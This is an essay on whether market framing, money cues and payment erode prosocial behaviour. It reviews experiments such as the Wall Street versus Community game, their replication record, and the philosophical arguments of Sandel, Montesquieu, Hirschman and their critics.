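# Do markets and money make people less cooperative? How reliable the evidence is

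## What is being claimed, and how it can be tested

Economists and moral philosophers have long asked whether markets make people treat one another better or worse. Over the past few decades, psychologists, economists and anthropologists have tried to answer this question with experiments on prosocial behaviour, which means acting at a cost to oneself to benefit others, for example by sharing, cooperating, helping or being honest. Many writers think that treating an activity as a market transaction makes people less prosocial. Others think that trade teaches people to deal fairly with strangers. The dispute is relevant to practical questions such as whether to pay blood donors, and lately to AI, which some expect to extend buying and selling into parts of life that now depend on goodwill.

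Offering someone a small payment for a favour may make them less likely to help, even though they would gain more than if they helped for free. Heyman and Ariely (2004), in *Effort for Payment*, asked 614 students at Berkeley and MIT how likely the average student would be to help someone load a sofa into a van. Each student read one version of the story and answered on a scale from 1 to 11. The ratings were lower for fifty cents than for no payment, and rose again at five dollars. Heyman and Ariely explain this by distinguishing two kinds of exchange. In a "social market", people help out of altruism and the size of any reward hardly matters. Mentioning money moves them into a "money market", where their effort depends on the pay, and fifty cents is too little to motivate much effort.

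The survey illustrates the worry that putting a price on a favour removes the goodwill behind it. But the students only predicted what other people would do, and the survey didn't observe anyone actually helping to move a sofa. It would take several more steps to show that markets gradually make people less kind.

### Five causes that go by one name

When writers say that "market framing erodes prosociality", they can mean any of five quite different things:

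- A market label changes the wording of a decision and leaves the payoffs alone. The best-known example is a game that experimenters introduced to some American students as the "Wall Street game" and to others as the "community game". According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, cooperation was more than twice as likely under the community name.
- A money cue is an incidental reminder of money before an unrelated task. The neighbour glances at a picture of banknotes, and then someone asks about the sofa.
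- A payment changes the stakes themselves. If paying for an act (or fining people for not doing it) weakens their other reasons for doing it, economists speak of crowding out.
- Market interaction means actual bargaining, buying or selling, with a counterpart who wants a good price too.
- Long exposure to markets is what a household or community has when it has lived by buying and selling for years or generations.

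Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the rest without further argument, so a money cue experiment is not enough to support a claim about market societies, nor is fair-mindedness among villagers enough to support a claim about paying blood donors. The effects may even run in opposite directions. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* reviews experiments in which people spent less time helping others after a money cue. It also describes an analysis of the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups, in which groups with more trade and currency showed more prosocial behaviour and trust. Both could be true, because a picture of banknotes takes seconds to look at, whereas a trading society has had generations to develop habits for dealing with strangers. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* sets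 out the argument that norms of treating strangers fairly evolved because they kept such dealings going.

Part of the difficulty is that the causes usually occur together in ordinary life. Offering a neighbour fifty cents for a favour is a payment, but it also reminds the neighbour of money and presents the favour as a job. Heyman and Ariely tried to separate these causes by offering some people a candy bar and others a candy bar with its price attached. In their data, the price tag was enough to make candy work like cash. Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash*, repeated the survey with 2,203 Americans and got a different result. Raising the reward from small to medium added 3.5 points to the ratings when the reward was cash, 1.2 points when it was candy and 1.1 points when it was candy with a price. The price tag made almost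 no difference, so the special effect of cash seems to depend on offering actual cash.

### What would count as erosion

Three outcomes also need to be distinguished. If the neighbour turns down the sofa job at fifty cents, that is a different choice in the same situation, and the neighbour may be as helpful as ever once the offer is withdrawn. If the neighbour, having once haggled over a sofa, also stops taking in parcels, where nobody had mentioned money, that is a spillover, meaning a change in behaviour outside the setting where payment was introduced. If the whole street comes to expect money for small favours, and still expects it after the offers stop, a norm has changed. "Erosion" is a fair word for the spillover and the changed norm, but not for a refusal that lasts only as long as the offer.

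Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, use their own eating habits to illustrate the difference between adapting to a situation and acquiring a new preference. After moving to Italy, both ate far more pasta than before, perhaps because the people around them did, or perhaps because they had come to like it more. What they ate back home in Santa Fe or Bogotá would show which. The equivalent test for incentives is to remove the incentive and see whether its effect on behavior persists. In their earlier working paper, Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009) describe an experiment in which people who had previously played under an incentive scheme contributed 26 percent less to a shared fund than people who had never played under it. That looks like a lasting effect, but they accept that results of this kind usually allow other explanations. In this case, the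 scheme had steered people to the contribution that earned them most, so they may simply have learned how to earn more.

Short laboratory experiments can also miss slow changes. Bowles and Polanía Reyes compare taking on new preferences to acquiring an accent, which happens slowly and mostly in youth. An experiment of an hour or two can detect a changed choice easily and a spillover with some ingenuity, but it is poorly suited to detecting a changed norm, the change that worries people most.

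### The games

Much of the evidence comes from economic games, in which people make choices that decide how much money they and others take home. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) explain in *Economic Games* that these games are useful because players have to give up money to look generous, whereas anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire. Five games come up often.

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Thielmann and colleagues use (the row player's comes first), it looks like this:

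| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Defect | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Defecting earns a player two more whatever the other does (7 against 5, or 3 against 1), so two players who each act in their own interest get 3 each, when they could have had 5 by cooperating. T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, and researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest total. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 people and found that people cooperate more when the gap between R and P is larger. An experimenter who wants to test the effect of a market label therefore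 has to keep every payoff fixed.

The public goods game is the same dilemma for a group. Say four people have $10 each and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with $20. But every dollar contributed returns only fifty cents to the person who gave it. Someone who keeps the $10 while the others contribute everything leaves with $25, and the others get $15 each. If nobody contributes, each leaves with $10.

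In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Thielmann and colleagues put average giving at about 30 percent, or $3 out of $10. Roughly a third of people give nothing, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more.

In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse the proposer's offer. If the proposer offers $3 out of $10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $7 and the responder gets $3. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, but real responders often reject small offers they find insulting. A decent offer could therefore come from kindness or from fear of being refused. Comparing it with what people give in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, helps to tell which.

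In the trust game, the trustor can keep 3 units or send them to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent. In the simple version, the trustee then chooses between sharing, which leaves both players with 6, and keeping everything, which leaves the trustee with 12 and the trustor with nothing. Sending roughly measures trust, though it could also reflect generosity, and returning measures trustworthiness.

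The games measure different things. In a dictator game, the player dividing the money doesn't have to predict what the other person will do. In a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect enough others to. A market label could make them cooperate less by lowering their expectations of how much their partners will cooperate, even if they care about their partners as much as before.

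### Does the result recur?

A single experiment can mislead by luck or by selection, so the first test of a finding is whether it can be replicated. Comparing the original result with later ones requires a measure of its size. The effect size (written d or g) is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. In the survey by Imada and colleagues, people who read about an unpaid favour gave an average rating of 6.15, and people who read about fifty cents gave 3.63. The gap is 2.52 points and the typical spread within a group was about 2.8, so d is 0.90. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.90 would mean that a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower one about 74 percent of the time. At a d of 0.2 the figure is 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the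 groups did not differ.

Published effect sizes tend to be too big because journals accept positive results more readily than null ones, a problem known as publication bias. The inflation is greatest in small studies, where only a large (and often lucky) difference passes the usual statistical threshold. Research on money cues fits this pattern. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) cites a pooled analysis of 246 such experiments with an average effect of 0.31, in which the smaller studies had the larger effects. Results were positive in 62 percent of the ordinary studies but in only 11 percent of the preregistered ones, in which researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Some of that gap may come from sceptics preregistering tests of effects they already doubted, but it seems too wide for that to explain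 all of it.

A direct replication runs the same design on new people, and a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a new design. The sofa experiment has been replicated both ways. Heyman and Ariely's second experiment was a conceptual replication in which 159 students dragged balls across a computer screen for three minutes, and those paid ten cents dragged fewer than those paid nothing. But the article contains many statistical errors. Imada and colleagues checked ten of its significance levels and found nine inconsistent with the test results printed beside them, and in 2021 Ariely and the journal acknowledged the problems in an expression of concern. The preregistered direct replication is therefore stronger evidence, and it also showed a drop at fifty cents, larger than in the original.

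Imada and colleagues then changed one feature by having 999 British participants rate every version of the story, starting with the unpaid one. The drop became a tiny rise, from 5.15 for no payment to 5.35 for fifty cents (d = 0.11). The unpaid favour may have served as a baseline that made any reward look like an improvement, or participants may have guessed what the researchers were after. A real neighbour hears one offer, not eight, which is some reason to prefer the first design. Still, the effect is fragile because it depends on people not comparing the offers.

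A failed direct replication counts against the finding itself, whereas a failed conceptual replication might only mean that the new design was poor, or that the true effect varies between equally reasonable designs (design heterogeneity). Even in a direct replication, deciding what counts as "the same design" takes judgement. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as its stimulus. A repeat today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live.

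Teams in that project tried to replicate positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 percent of the papers replicated by the usual test of statistical significance, though other criteria gave rates from 29 to 75 percent. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which is roughly a drop in Cohen's d from 0.5 to 0.2 for two groups of equal size. If nobody has repeated a positive finding, it seems sensible to start by assuming that it has an even chance of replicating and that the effect is much smaller than reported.

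### Is it about markets, and does it travel?

A result can replicate every time and still have little to do with markets. *Consumer or Citizen* (Fosgaard et al.) reports less prosocial behaviour in a public goods game that simulates a market than in one that does not. How much we can learn about markets from this depends on whether the two versions match in everything else. If a market group played ten rounds and its comparison group decided only once, the repetition might explain the difference. If the market version also pitted people against rivals, competition might explain it. Many findings that replicate come from experiments that don't isolate the market element.

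A result may also fail to hold outside the laboratory. Bowles and Polanía Reyes give four reasons for doubt. Participants know that a researcher is watching. They usually deal with anonymous partners they cannot talk to. They often differ from the population of interest (many are students). Researchers choose games that leave room for ethical behaviour, which some real markets do not. For these reasons, the amounts measured in the laboratory do not transfer outside it. In one experiment, for example, people who reported never having given to charity gave 60 percent of their laboratory money to one. But the four reasons do not establish in which direction the results are off.

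Field experiments, in which people go about their usual business without knowing they are being studied, remove some of these doubts. But they are harder to control, and they mostly cannot test the effects of long exposure to markets, since researchers cannot assign villages to trade for a century. Evidence on those effects has to come from comparing places that also differ in many other ways.

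## Three views of what markets do to cooperation

People argued about what markets do to morals long before anyone ran experiments. The corrosion view is that markets weaken the motives and norms that lead people to help one another. The civilising view is that markets strengthen fairness and trust, especially towards strangers. The context view is that the effect depends on the market's rules, what people expect of one another and the norms they already hold, so markets have no general moral effect.

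### The corrosion view

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave this view its most famous statement. *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) recounts how they argued, in the *Communist Manifesto* and other early works, that capitalism erodes love, family and patriotism, and that money dissolves social bonds. English conservatives had said much the same in the 1730s. Marx expected economic crises and a revolution to end capitalism, and it was later writers who argued that it would collapse for lack of morals. Fred Hirsch, a British economist, argued in 1976 that markets depend on habits such as truthfulness and trust, which people had inherited from an older, more religious society, and that a system built on self-interest uses up these habits without replacing them.

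The best-known defender of this view today is the philosopher Michael Sandel. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), he makes two arguments that are easy to confuse: that putting a price on something changes what it means, and that it weakens people's motives for doing good.

Sandel's 2012 essay in Boston Review illustrates the change of meaning with a best man who buys his wedding toast online for $149. The speech may move the couple to tears, but most couples would think less of it if they learned he had bought it. Sandel calls this corruption. In a passage of the book that the Independent Institute quotes, he says we corrupt something when we treat it "according to a lower norm than is appropriate to it".

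Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, discusses a harder case. Canada bans walrus hunting but lets Inuit communities, who have long lived by it, kill a fixed number. In the 1990s the government agreed to let them sell part of this quota to trophy hunters, who pay at least $6,000 to shoot a walrus at close range from a boat. The number of walruses killed stays the same, and the Inuit keep the meat and earn an income. Sandel still objects, partly because the Inuit are selling an exemption that was meant to respect their way of life. Nobody has become less generous in this case, so no experiment on prosocial behaviour could show whether Sandel is right.

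The argument about motives is different because it predicts what people will do. Sandel's main example is a survey in a Swiss village, where 51 percent of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste site. When the researchers added a yearly payment to the proposal, support fell to 25 percent. Sandel thinks the villagers had seen accepting the site as a civic duty until the money made it look like taking a bribe. The sociologist Richard Titmuss had made a similar argument that paying for blood weakens people's wish to give it.

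Sandel's argument requires only that payment sometimes displaces other motives. He grants that a large enough sum would outweigh the lost goodwill, and he says that when the loss has the larger effect is "an empirical question."

Sandel makes a bolder claim about the long run, which is that altruism is like a muscle that grows with exercise and wastes away without it. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that altruism is scarce, so society should rely on self-interest where prices work and save altruism for where they don't. Suppose a city starts paying blood donors who used to give for nothing. Arrow's view implies that they should have more goodwill left over for their neighbours, while Sandel's implies that they should gradually have less. Sandel supports his view with Aristotle's claim that people become just by acting justly, and with the example of a couple whose love deepens as they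 call on it, but neither shows how payment would affect the donors' goodwill.

Even good evidence that markets weaken altruism wouldn't settle which markets to allow, as Debra Satz points out in *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review. A hospital short of blood might reasonably accept less goodwill in exchange for more donors.

### Is the meaning of payment a convention?

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski criticise the argument about meaning in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015). They call it a semiotic objection, meaning one that holds a sale wrong because of what it communicates, even if it exploits and harms nobody. They reply that money means whatever a culture takes it to mean. Their evidence, summarised by Sparks in *Can't Buy Me Love*, is that people hold varied attitudes towards things they buy. People pay for dogs and love them, and collectors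 pay for paintings and revere them. In some cultures money regularly changes hands for sex, with no sign that people there regard sex as a mere commodity.

Brennan and Jaworski write in their book that "when there is a clash between semiotics and consequences, consequences win" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). For example, if a market in kidneys would increase the supply without violating anyone's rights, but custom makes the sale look degrading, they would keep the market and try to change the custom.

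Jacob Sparks accepts much of this but argues that one part of the meaning is not a convention. Buying something shows a preference for it over the available alternatives, and sometimes the alternative is something nobody can sell. Admiration, for instance, is a response to qualities that someone finds admirable, so a payment can buy only an imitation of it. A politician who keeps buying votes and makes no effort to win them seems not to care much about the voters' actual approval, whatever the local customs about money. Sparks concedes that the politician could reply that he does care but also wants to be sure of winning. A single purchase therefore proves little, and Sparks puts more weight on what a society expresses by permitting the trade at all.

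In *Expressive Objections to Markets*, Layman (2016) grants that symbols are conventional and matter less than the benefits of a market, but denies that Sandel's side has to rely on symbols. Many critics think that certain sales involve a wrong attitude towards the thing sold, which is a moral claim rather than a claim about signs. *The Meaning of a Market* distinguishes what a sign expresses from what it indicates. Smoke can express a call to war only because people have agreed on that signal, and they could agree on another, but they can't change what smoke indicates about its cause.

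These replies successfully defend part of Sandel's argument. Sparks's version is convincing for votes and friendship, where the bought thing differs from the given one, but less convincing for kidneys, since Sandel himself says that a bought kidney works. Brennan and Jaworski's objection doesn't address the argument about motives. If people somewhere take an offer of money for a favour as an insult, the offer will make them less willing to do the favour, even though the custom could have been different. Brennan and Jaworski's position does imply that such effects should vary between cultures and change as customs change, which researchers can check.

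### The civilising view

Many people in the eighteenth century believed that trade improves people. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle, and scholars still call this idea *doux commerce* (gentle commerce). One of his reasons, in the Online Library of Liberty translation, is that trade teaches people how other nations live, which lets them compare customs and cures them of prejudice.

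The most detailed account Hirschman found of how this was supposed to work was in Samuel Ricard's commercial handbook, first published in 1704. Ricard's merchant learns to be honest because success depends on it. He avoids vice, or at least the appearance of vice, because a scandal would damage his credit. Adam Smith likewise observed that merchants need a reputation for fairness to succeed, as McRorie (2026) notes in *Markets and Moral Formation*.

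Smith had another argument that does not involve reputation. In the lectures at AdamSmithWorks, he says that depending on others corrupts people and independence makes them honest. In Glasgow, where almost nobody kept more than one servant, several years could pass without a capital crime, while Edinburgh had some every year. Smith thought this was because commerce gives ordinary people better wages than any other way of life, and nobody who can earn a decent living will risk robbing travellers. The comparison is weak evidence because the two cities differed in other ways too.

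Montesquieu thought the improvement was only partial. In *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce*, the twentieth book of the same work, he says that commerce gives people a sense of "exact justice", which keeps them from banditry but also works against the virtue of not always insisting on one's own interests. In countries where the commercial spirit governs everything, he adds, people do even the smallest acts of humanity for money. He would therefore expect a trading people to pay their debts on time and to charge their neighbours for small favours. Economic games could in principle detect this combination. People should deal fairly in the trust game, where the trustee owes something to the person who trusted them, but give less in the dictator game, where the recipient has no claim.

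Virgil Storr and Ginny Choi make the modern case for the civilising view in *Do Markets Corrupt Our Morals?* (2019), arguing that markets do not. They think markets reward people for behaving well and so give them practice in it. McRorie cites the book, along with other work, for bargaining experiments in which players reward partners they find fair or trustworthy, even at a cost to themselves. In a 2023 survey of the quantitative research, which McRorie also quotes, Choi and Storr accept that there is no obvious consensus but conclude that on balance the studies favour the civilising view.

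If a tally of that sort combines studies of money cues, laboratory trading and comparisons of whole societies, its balance will depend partly on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run, and publication bias can skew it further. Herbert Gintis, replying to Sandel in Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*, makes the broader historical claim that tolerance, equality and democracy have flourished in market societies "and nowhere else". Even if that is true, those societies also tend to be rich and to have working courts, so trade may not be the cause.

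### The context view

Hirschman noticed that the defenders and critics of markets had mostly ignored one another for two centuries. His survey covers the idea of gentle commerce and the idea that markets destroy their own moral foundations, then adds two theses about the feudal order that came before market society. According to the "feudal-shackles" thesis, the trouble in market societies comes from the parts of the old order that survive. Joseph Schumpeter, for example, blamed imperialism and war on an aristocratic taste for heroics that capitalism had been too weak to displace. The "feudal-blessings" thesis is that the old order leaves something valuable behind. Louis Hartz thought the United States suffered from having no feudal past, because it lacked the variety of political ideas that Europe's conflicts had produced.

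Hirschman thinks most of these theses can be true at once. Trading builds trust and empathy, but it also teaches people to calculate. The moral basis of a market society is therefore "constantly depleted and replenished at the same time". Which effect is larger will differ between countries and periods.

This position can explain any result after the fact, so it is testable only when someone states in advance which conditions lead to which outcome. Hirschman accepts that this needs doing but does little of it. He does identify one condition, that people deal with each other long enough to form ties. In the textbook model of perfect competition, many anonymous buyers and sellers take the price as given, and nobody bargains or gets to know anyone. Any gentle effects of commerce must therefore come from markets that fall short of this model, as most real markets do.

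Christina McRorie's essay of September 2026 tries to identify more of the conditions. McRorie argues that the debate has stalled because both sides rely on anecdotes and on disputed descriptions of what exchange is. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes traders who learn to want more and more, while Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden describe people who cooperate for mutual benefit, and neither description will persuade a reader who already accepts the other. Writers who use data often choose the studies that suit them. McRorie's example is Sandel, who uses cases in which payment crowds out goodwill but does not discuss "crowding in", where payment reinforces people's other motives. McRorie would ask "under what conditions" markets are good or bad for character, rather than which of the two they are.

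McRorie concludes from the research that reputation and competition encourage sellers to behave ethically if buyers care about the behaviour, can observe it and can take their business elsewhere. Animal farming fails the second condition because shoppers can find out little about how farmers treat their animals. A farmer who pays for more humane methods may therefore be unable to recover the cost, and competition then pushes standards down. Corporate scandals fit the same account. Firms often damage their reputations badly by defrauding customers, but less by violating environmental rules or harming people who do no business with them.

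These conditions are specific enough for evidence to count against them, which is an advance on Hirschman. But they mostly explain why people behave well when someone is watching. A seller who is honest for fear of losing customers may not be honest when no customer could find out, and McRorie says only that good conduct "arguably" becomes virtue over time. The same doubt applies to Ricard's merchant, who may only be keeping up appearances. McRorie also warns against generalising from single studies, yet takes most of the published findings at face value, and turning to empirical evidence will help only as far as those findings replicate.

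Some writers doubt that experiments can show how markets affect morals. *Morals and Markets: A Response*, a critique of a well-known 2013 trading experiment, argues that markets are hard to simulate in a laboratory and that moral erosion is hard to define, let alone measure. Kanitsar (2023), in *Putting Morals into Economics*, objects that economists who study morality tend to reduce it to something individuals do to correct inefficient markets. This objection is fair when applied to Sandel's argument about meaning, which such research leaves out. It matters less for claims about whether people share, help and keep their word.

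### Where the views part

Fourcade and Healy's *Moral Views of Market Society* (2007) found that the rival views in Hirschman's survey persist both as theories of how market societies work and as moral arguments about them. Evidence about behaviour bears mainly on the theories. The theories differ on six questions. Few proponents of each view have taken a position on all six, so the predictions below are what each view implies.

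| Question | Corrosion view | Civilising view | Context view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do market labels change motives or expectations? | Motives: people care less about their partners, so they cooperate less even with someone they know has cooperated | Neither for the worse: people associate markets with fair dealing | Mainly expectations: people cooperate less where the label makes them expect selfish partners |
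| Do money cues matter? | Yes: a reminder of money makes people less helpful | Not for the worse | Little on average, with any effect depending on what money means in that setting |
| Does payment displace goodwill? | Yes, and goodwill stays lower after the payment stops | Rarely: payment adds a reason to help | Sometimes: it can displace goodwill if it looks like a bribe and strengthen it if it looks like thanks |
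| Does trading displace goodwill? | Yes: traders become readier to harm others for gain | No: traders learn to treat partners fairly and carry the habit elsewhere | It depends on whether traders care about the harm, can see it and have other people to deal with |
| Are market societies less fair? | Yes | No: they are fairer, above all towards strangers | No consistent pattern after allowing for law, religion and other institutions |
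| Does exposure change people over time? | Yes: they become less prosocial, even outside markets | Yes: they become more honest and trusting, even outside markets | In either direction, depending on the market and the norms people bring to it |

The first question is hard to answer with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because players who expect the other to defect and players who have stopped caring both defect. An experimenter can separate them by letting one player move first and telling the other what the first player did. Second players who know that the first has cooperated can't be defecting out of pessimism. If a market label still lowers cooperation among them, it must be changing what they want or what they think the situation calls for.

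The last two questions also need different evidence. Joseph Henrich and others have compared fairness across societies with more and less trade, but a society may trade a lot because its people were already fair to strangers. To learn whether markets made them fair, researchers have to observe people before and after their exposure to markets changes, or compare similar groups when only one gained access to markets by chance.

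A view can be right even if the evidence doesn't favor it on all six questions, and some questions matter more to one writer than to another. Sandel's case doesn't rest on money cues, so finding that they have no effect would weaken it little. Finding that goodwill reliably returns as soon as payments stop would weaken it more, because goodwill that has wasted away like an unused muscle should take time to recover. The context view is the hardest to refute. The strongest evidence against it would be an effect in the same direction, and of similar size, across many different settings.

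## Does calling a game a market lower cooperation?

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game, first with American college students and then with Israeli pilots. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues include the result in a table of label experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). They report that 48 people played seven rounds with the same partner, and that cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name.

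Liberman and colleagues compared how well the game's name and the players' reputations predicted cooperation. They asked people who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, to predict how they would play. These predictions did not distinguish the players who cooperated from those who defected. The predictors also expected the name to matter much less than it did, both in the first round and over the whole game.

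Character still seems to matter, because the experiment showed only that acquaintances are bad at predicting cooperation, and a direct measure of how much people care about others does better. Bernold and colleagues had people make 15 choices about dividing money with a stranger and then play one round of a public goods game. When the game had the Community name, people who had divided the money more generously also contributed more to the pot (a correlation of 0.64). With the Wall Street name, the correlation was only 0.21, which could be chance in a group of 48. Concern for others may therefore predict cooperation less well when a game has a name like Wall Street.

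The 34.6-point gap is also very imprecise. If 24 people had made a single choice under each name, the margin of error would be nearly 30 points in either direction. Seven rounds provide less information than seven independent choices would, because partners react to each other and one early defection can reduce cooperation for the rest of the game.

### Smaller effects in later tests

Several groups have since tried similar names. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) compared a Community Game with a Stock Market Game, and *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott) compared "community" with "stock exchange". *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) used a public goods game called either the Teamwork Game or the Paying Taxes Game. The figures below come from Bernold and colleagues' table,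 which also includes two smaller experiments with a market-like name. A positive gap means more cooperation under the name listed first.

| Names compared | Game | People | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, Wall Street (Liberman and colleagues) | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | +34.6 |
| Community, Stock Market (Ellingsen and colleagues) | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 448 | +18.5 |
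| Community, Stock Exchange (Columbus and colleagues) | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 204 | +10.7 |
| Community, Banker | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 52 | −8.9 |
| Teamwork, Paying Taxes (Eriksson and Strimling) | Public goods game, one round | 528 | +8.7 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | Public goods game, one round | 93 | −0.5 |

Only about a third of the 528 people in the Teamwork experiment saw either name. The others played an unnamed version, so the total is misleading.

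The closest thing to a direct replication is a 2011 online experiment in which 400 Americans and others played a prisoner's dilemma once. The experimenters replaced "Wall Street" with "Profit" because Wall Street had become so unpopular in the United States. Cooperation was 65 percent in the Community Game and 58 percent in the Profit Game. None of the later tests in the table repeated the original design of seven rounds with the same partner, so it is hard to say whether luck inflated the original result or repetition makes the effect larger.

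The average gap across the five prisoner's dilemma results, weighted by the number of people, is about 13 percentage points. With cooperation rates near one half, that is an effect size of roughly 0.25. This estimate is only a rough guide because the designs differ so much, and publication bias has probably inflated it. Still, the game's name seems to have a real effect on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though a much smaller one than the original experiment suggested. The evidence from public goods games is weaker.

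### Is it the market name or the community name?

Most of these experiments compare a market name with a friendly one. If people cooperate less under the market name, that name may have lowered cooperation, or the friendly name may have raised it. Only the first would support the corrosion view. To tell which happened, experimenters need a third group that plays the game without a suggestive name.

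Bernold and colleagues told 188 people in Zurich that they were playing the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or, as a neutral comparison, just the "Game". Players in groups of four received 20 points each, and the experimenters multiplied whatever they contributed to the group by 1.6. In a single round, players contributed an average of 10.5 points under the neutral name, 11.2 under Community, 11.5 under Wall Street and 11.9 under Environment. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

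The same people then played ten more rounds, joining a new group each time and seeing the results after every round. They contributed an average of 11.2 points under Community, 9.6 under Environment, 8.3 with no special name and 7.4 under Wall Street. About three quarters of the gap between Community and Wall Street came from people contributing more under Community than with no special name. The difference between Wall Street and no special name was not statistically significant.

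Even the Community effect is less certain than it appears. Bernold and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the gap with Wall Street, but players who keep changing groups influence one another, so their results within a session are not independent. There were only two sessions under each name. If the names had no effect, both Community sessions would still come out ahead of both Wall Street sessions one time in six.

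Eriksson and Strimling suggest that an unfriendly name could lower cooperation by keeping people from thinking of something friendlier, rather than by adding a harmful association. They described an unnamed public goods game to 193 people and asked how much of 100 units they would contribute. Those who were reminded of teamwork said they would give 55.9 on average, and the rest 44.7. Whether the game reminded them of paying taxes made no difference. In a separate group, people who read about the "Paying Taxes Game" offered 40.7, against 56.9 for the "Teamwork Game". Eriksson and Strimling think the tax name stopped people from thinking of teamwork, as many otherwise would have. Nobody in these two studies had real money at stake, and the gap between the two names was smaller when the researchers repeated the comparison with a chance of payment.

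The choice of market name also matters. Wall Street, the stock exchange and bankers all belong to finance, where many people expect ruthless behaviour. A game called the "Corner Shop Game" might have quite different effects. Eriksson and Strimling cite a Japanese study in which people who thought a game resembled a business transaction cooperated about as much as those who didn't.

### What people want and what they expect

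A market name could lower cooperation through expectations alone, as an example shows.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Imagine a player who values mutual cooperation for its own sake, as if it were worth 3 extra points, so that it is worth 6 to her in all. If p is the chance that her partner cooperates, her choices are worth:

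- Cooperate: 6p + 0(1 − p) = 6p
- Defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

She does better by cooperating if 6p is more than 4p + 1, that is, if p is above one half. Say she hears "Community Game" and puts p at 0.6. Cooperating is then worth 3.6 and defecting 3.4, so she cooperates. If she hears "Wall Street Game" and puts p at 0.4, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so she defects, even though she values cooperation just as much as before.

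A change in what she wants could also have made her switch. If p stays at 0.6 but the Wall Street name lowers the extra value of mutual cooperation from 3 points to 2.5, cooperating is worth 3.3 points to her, so she defects.

When both players are like this one, each wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Ellingsen and colleagues argue that names work as "coordination devices" that help players guess which outcome to expect.

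### Evidence that names change expectations

Ellingsen and colleagues tested this by changing the game. The gap in cooperation between the Community and Stock Market names disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own move. It also disappeared when the players moved in turn, which suggests that the Community name had not made people want to cooperate.

The example shows why moving in turn would help. A player who has seen her partner cooperate gets the equivalent of 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so she cooperates whatever the game is called. A partner who understands this can safely cooperate first, so neither player needs the game's name to predict what the other will do.

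But this test could miss a small change in what people want. If the market name reduced the extra value from 3 points to 2.5, a player whose partner had already cooperated would still cooperate, because cooperating would be worth 5.5 points to her and defecting only 5. The extra value would have to fall below 2 before she defected. In a large group, some people should be close enough to that threshold that even a small change would make them defect, so finding no effect is still evidence against the motive explanation, though it doesn't rule out a weak effect on motives.

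Dictator games offer another test because only one player makes a choice, so expectations about what the other will do don't matter. Bernold and colleagues cite three experiments, two of them online, in which economists gave dictator games different names and found that giving stayed the same. The same economists ran the online test of the Community and Profit names, which showed that names could affect this kind of participant when both players had a choice. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) found the same pattern with different wording. Describing the choice as giving or as taking changed what people did and expected in the prisoner's dilemma, but had no effect in the dictator game.

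Other researchers have asked players what they expect. In Eriksson and Strimling's studies with hypothetical money, people who expected the same contributions from others planned to contribute about the same themselves, whether or not they had teamwork in mind. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) describes a repeated game in which one player moved before the other. Contributions were higher under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, the reverse of the usual result, but the difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them.

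The expectations people report may be a result of their choices rather than a cause. Someone who has decided to keep the money may say that everyone else will do the same, as an excuse. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this problem in the versions where they changed who could choose, so those versions are better evidence.

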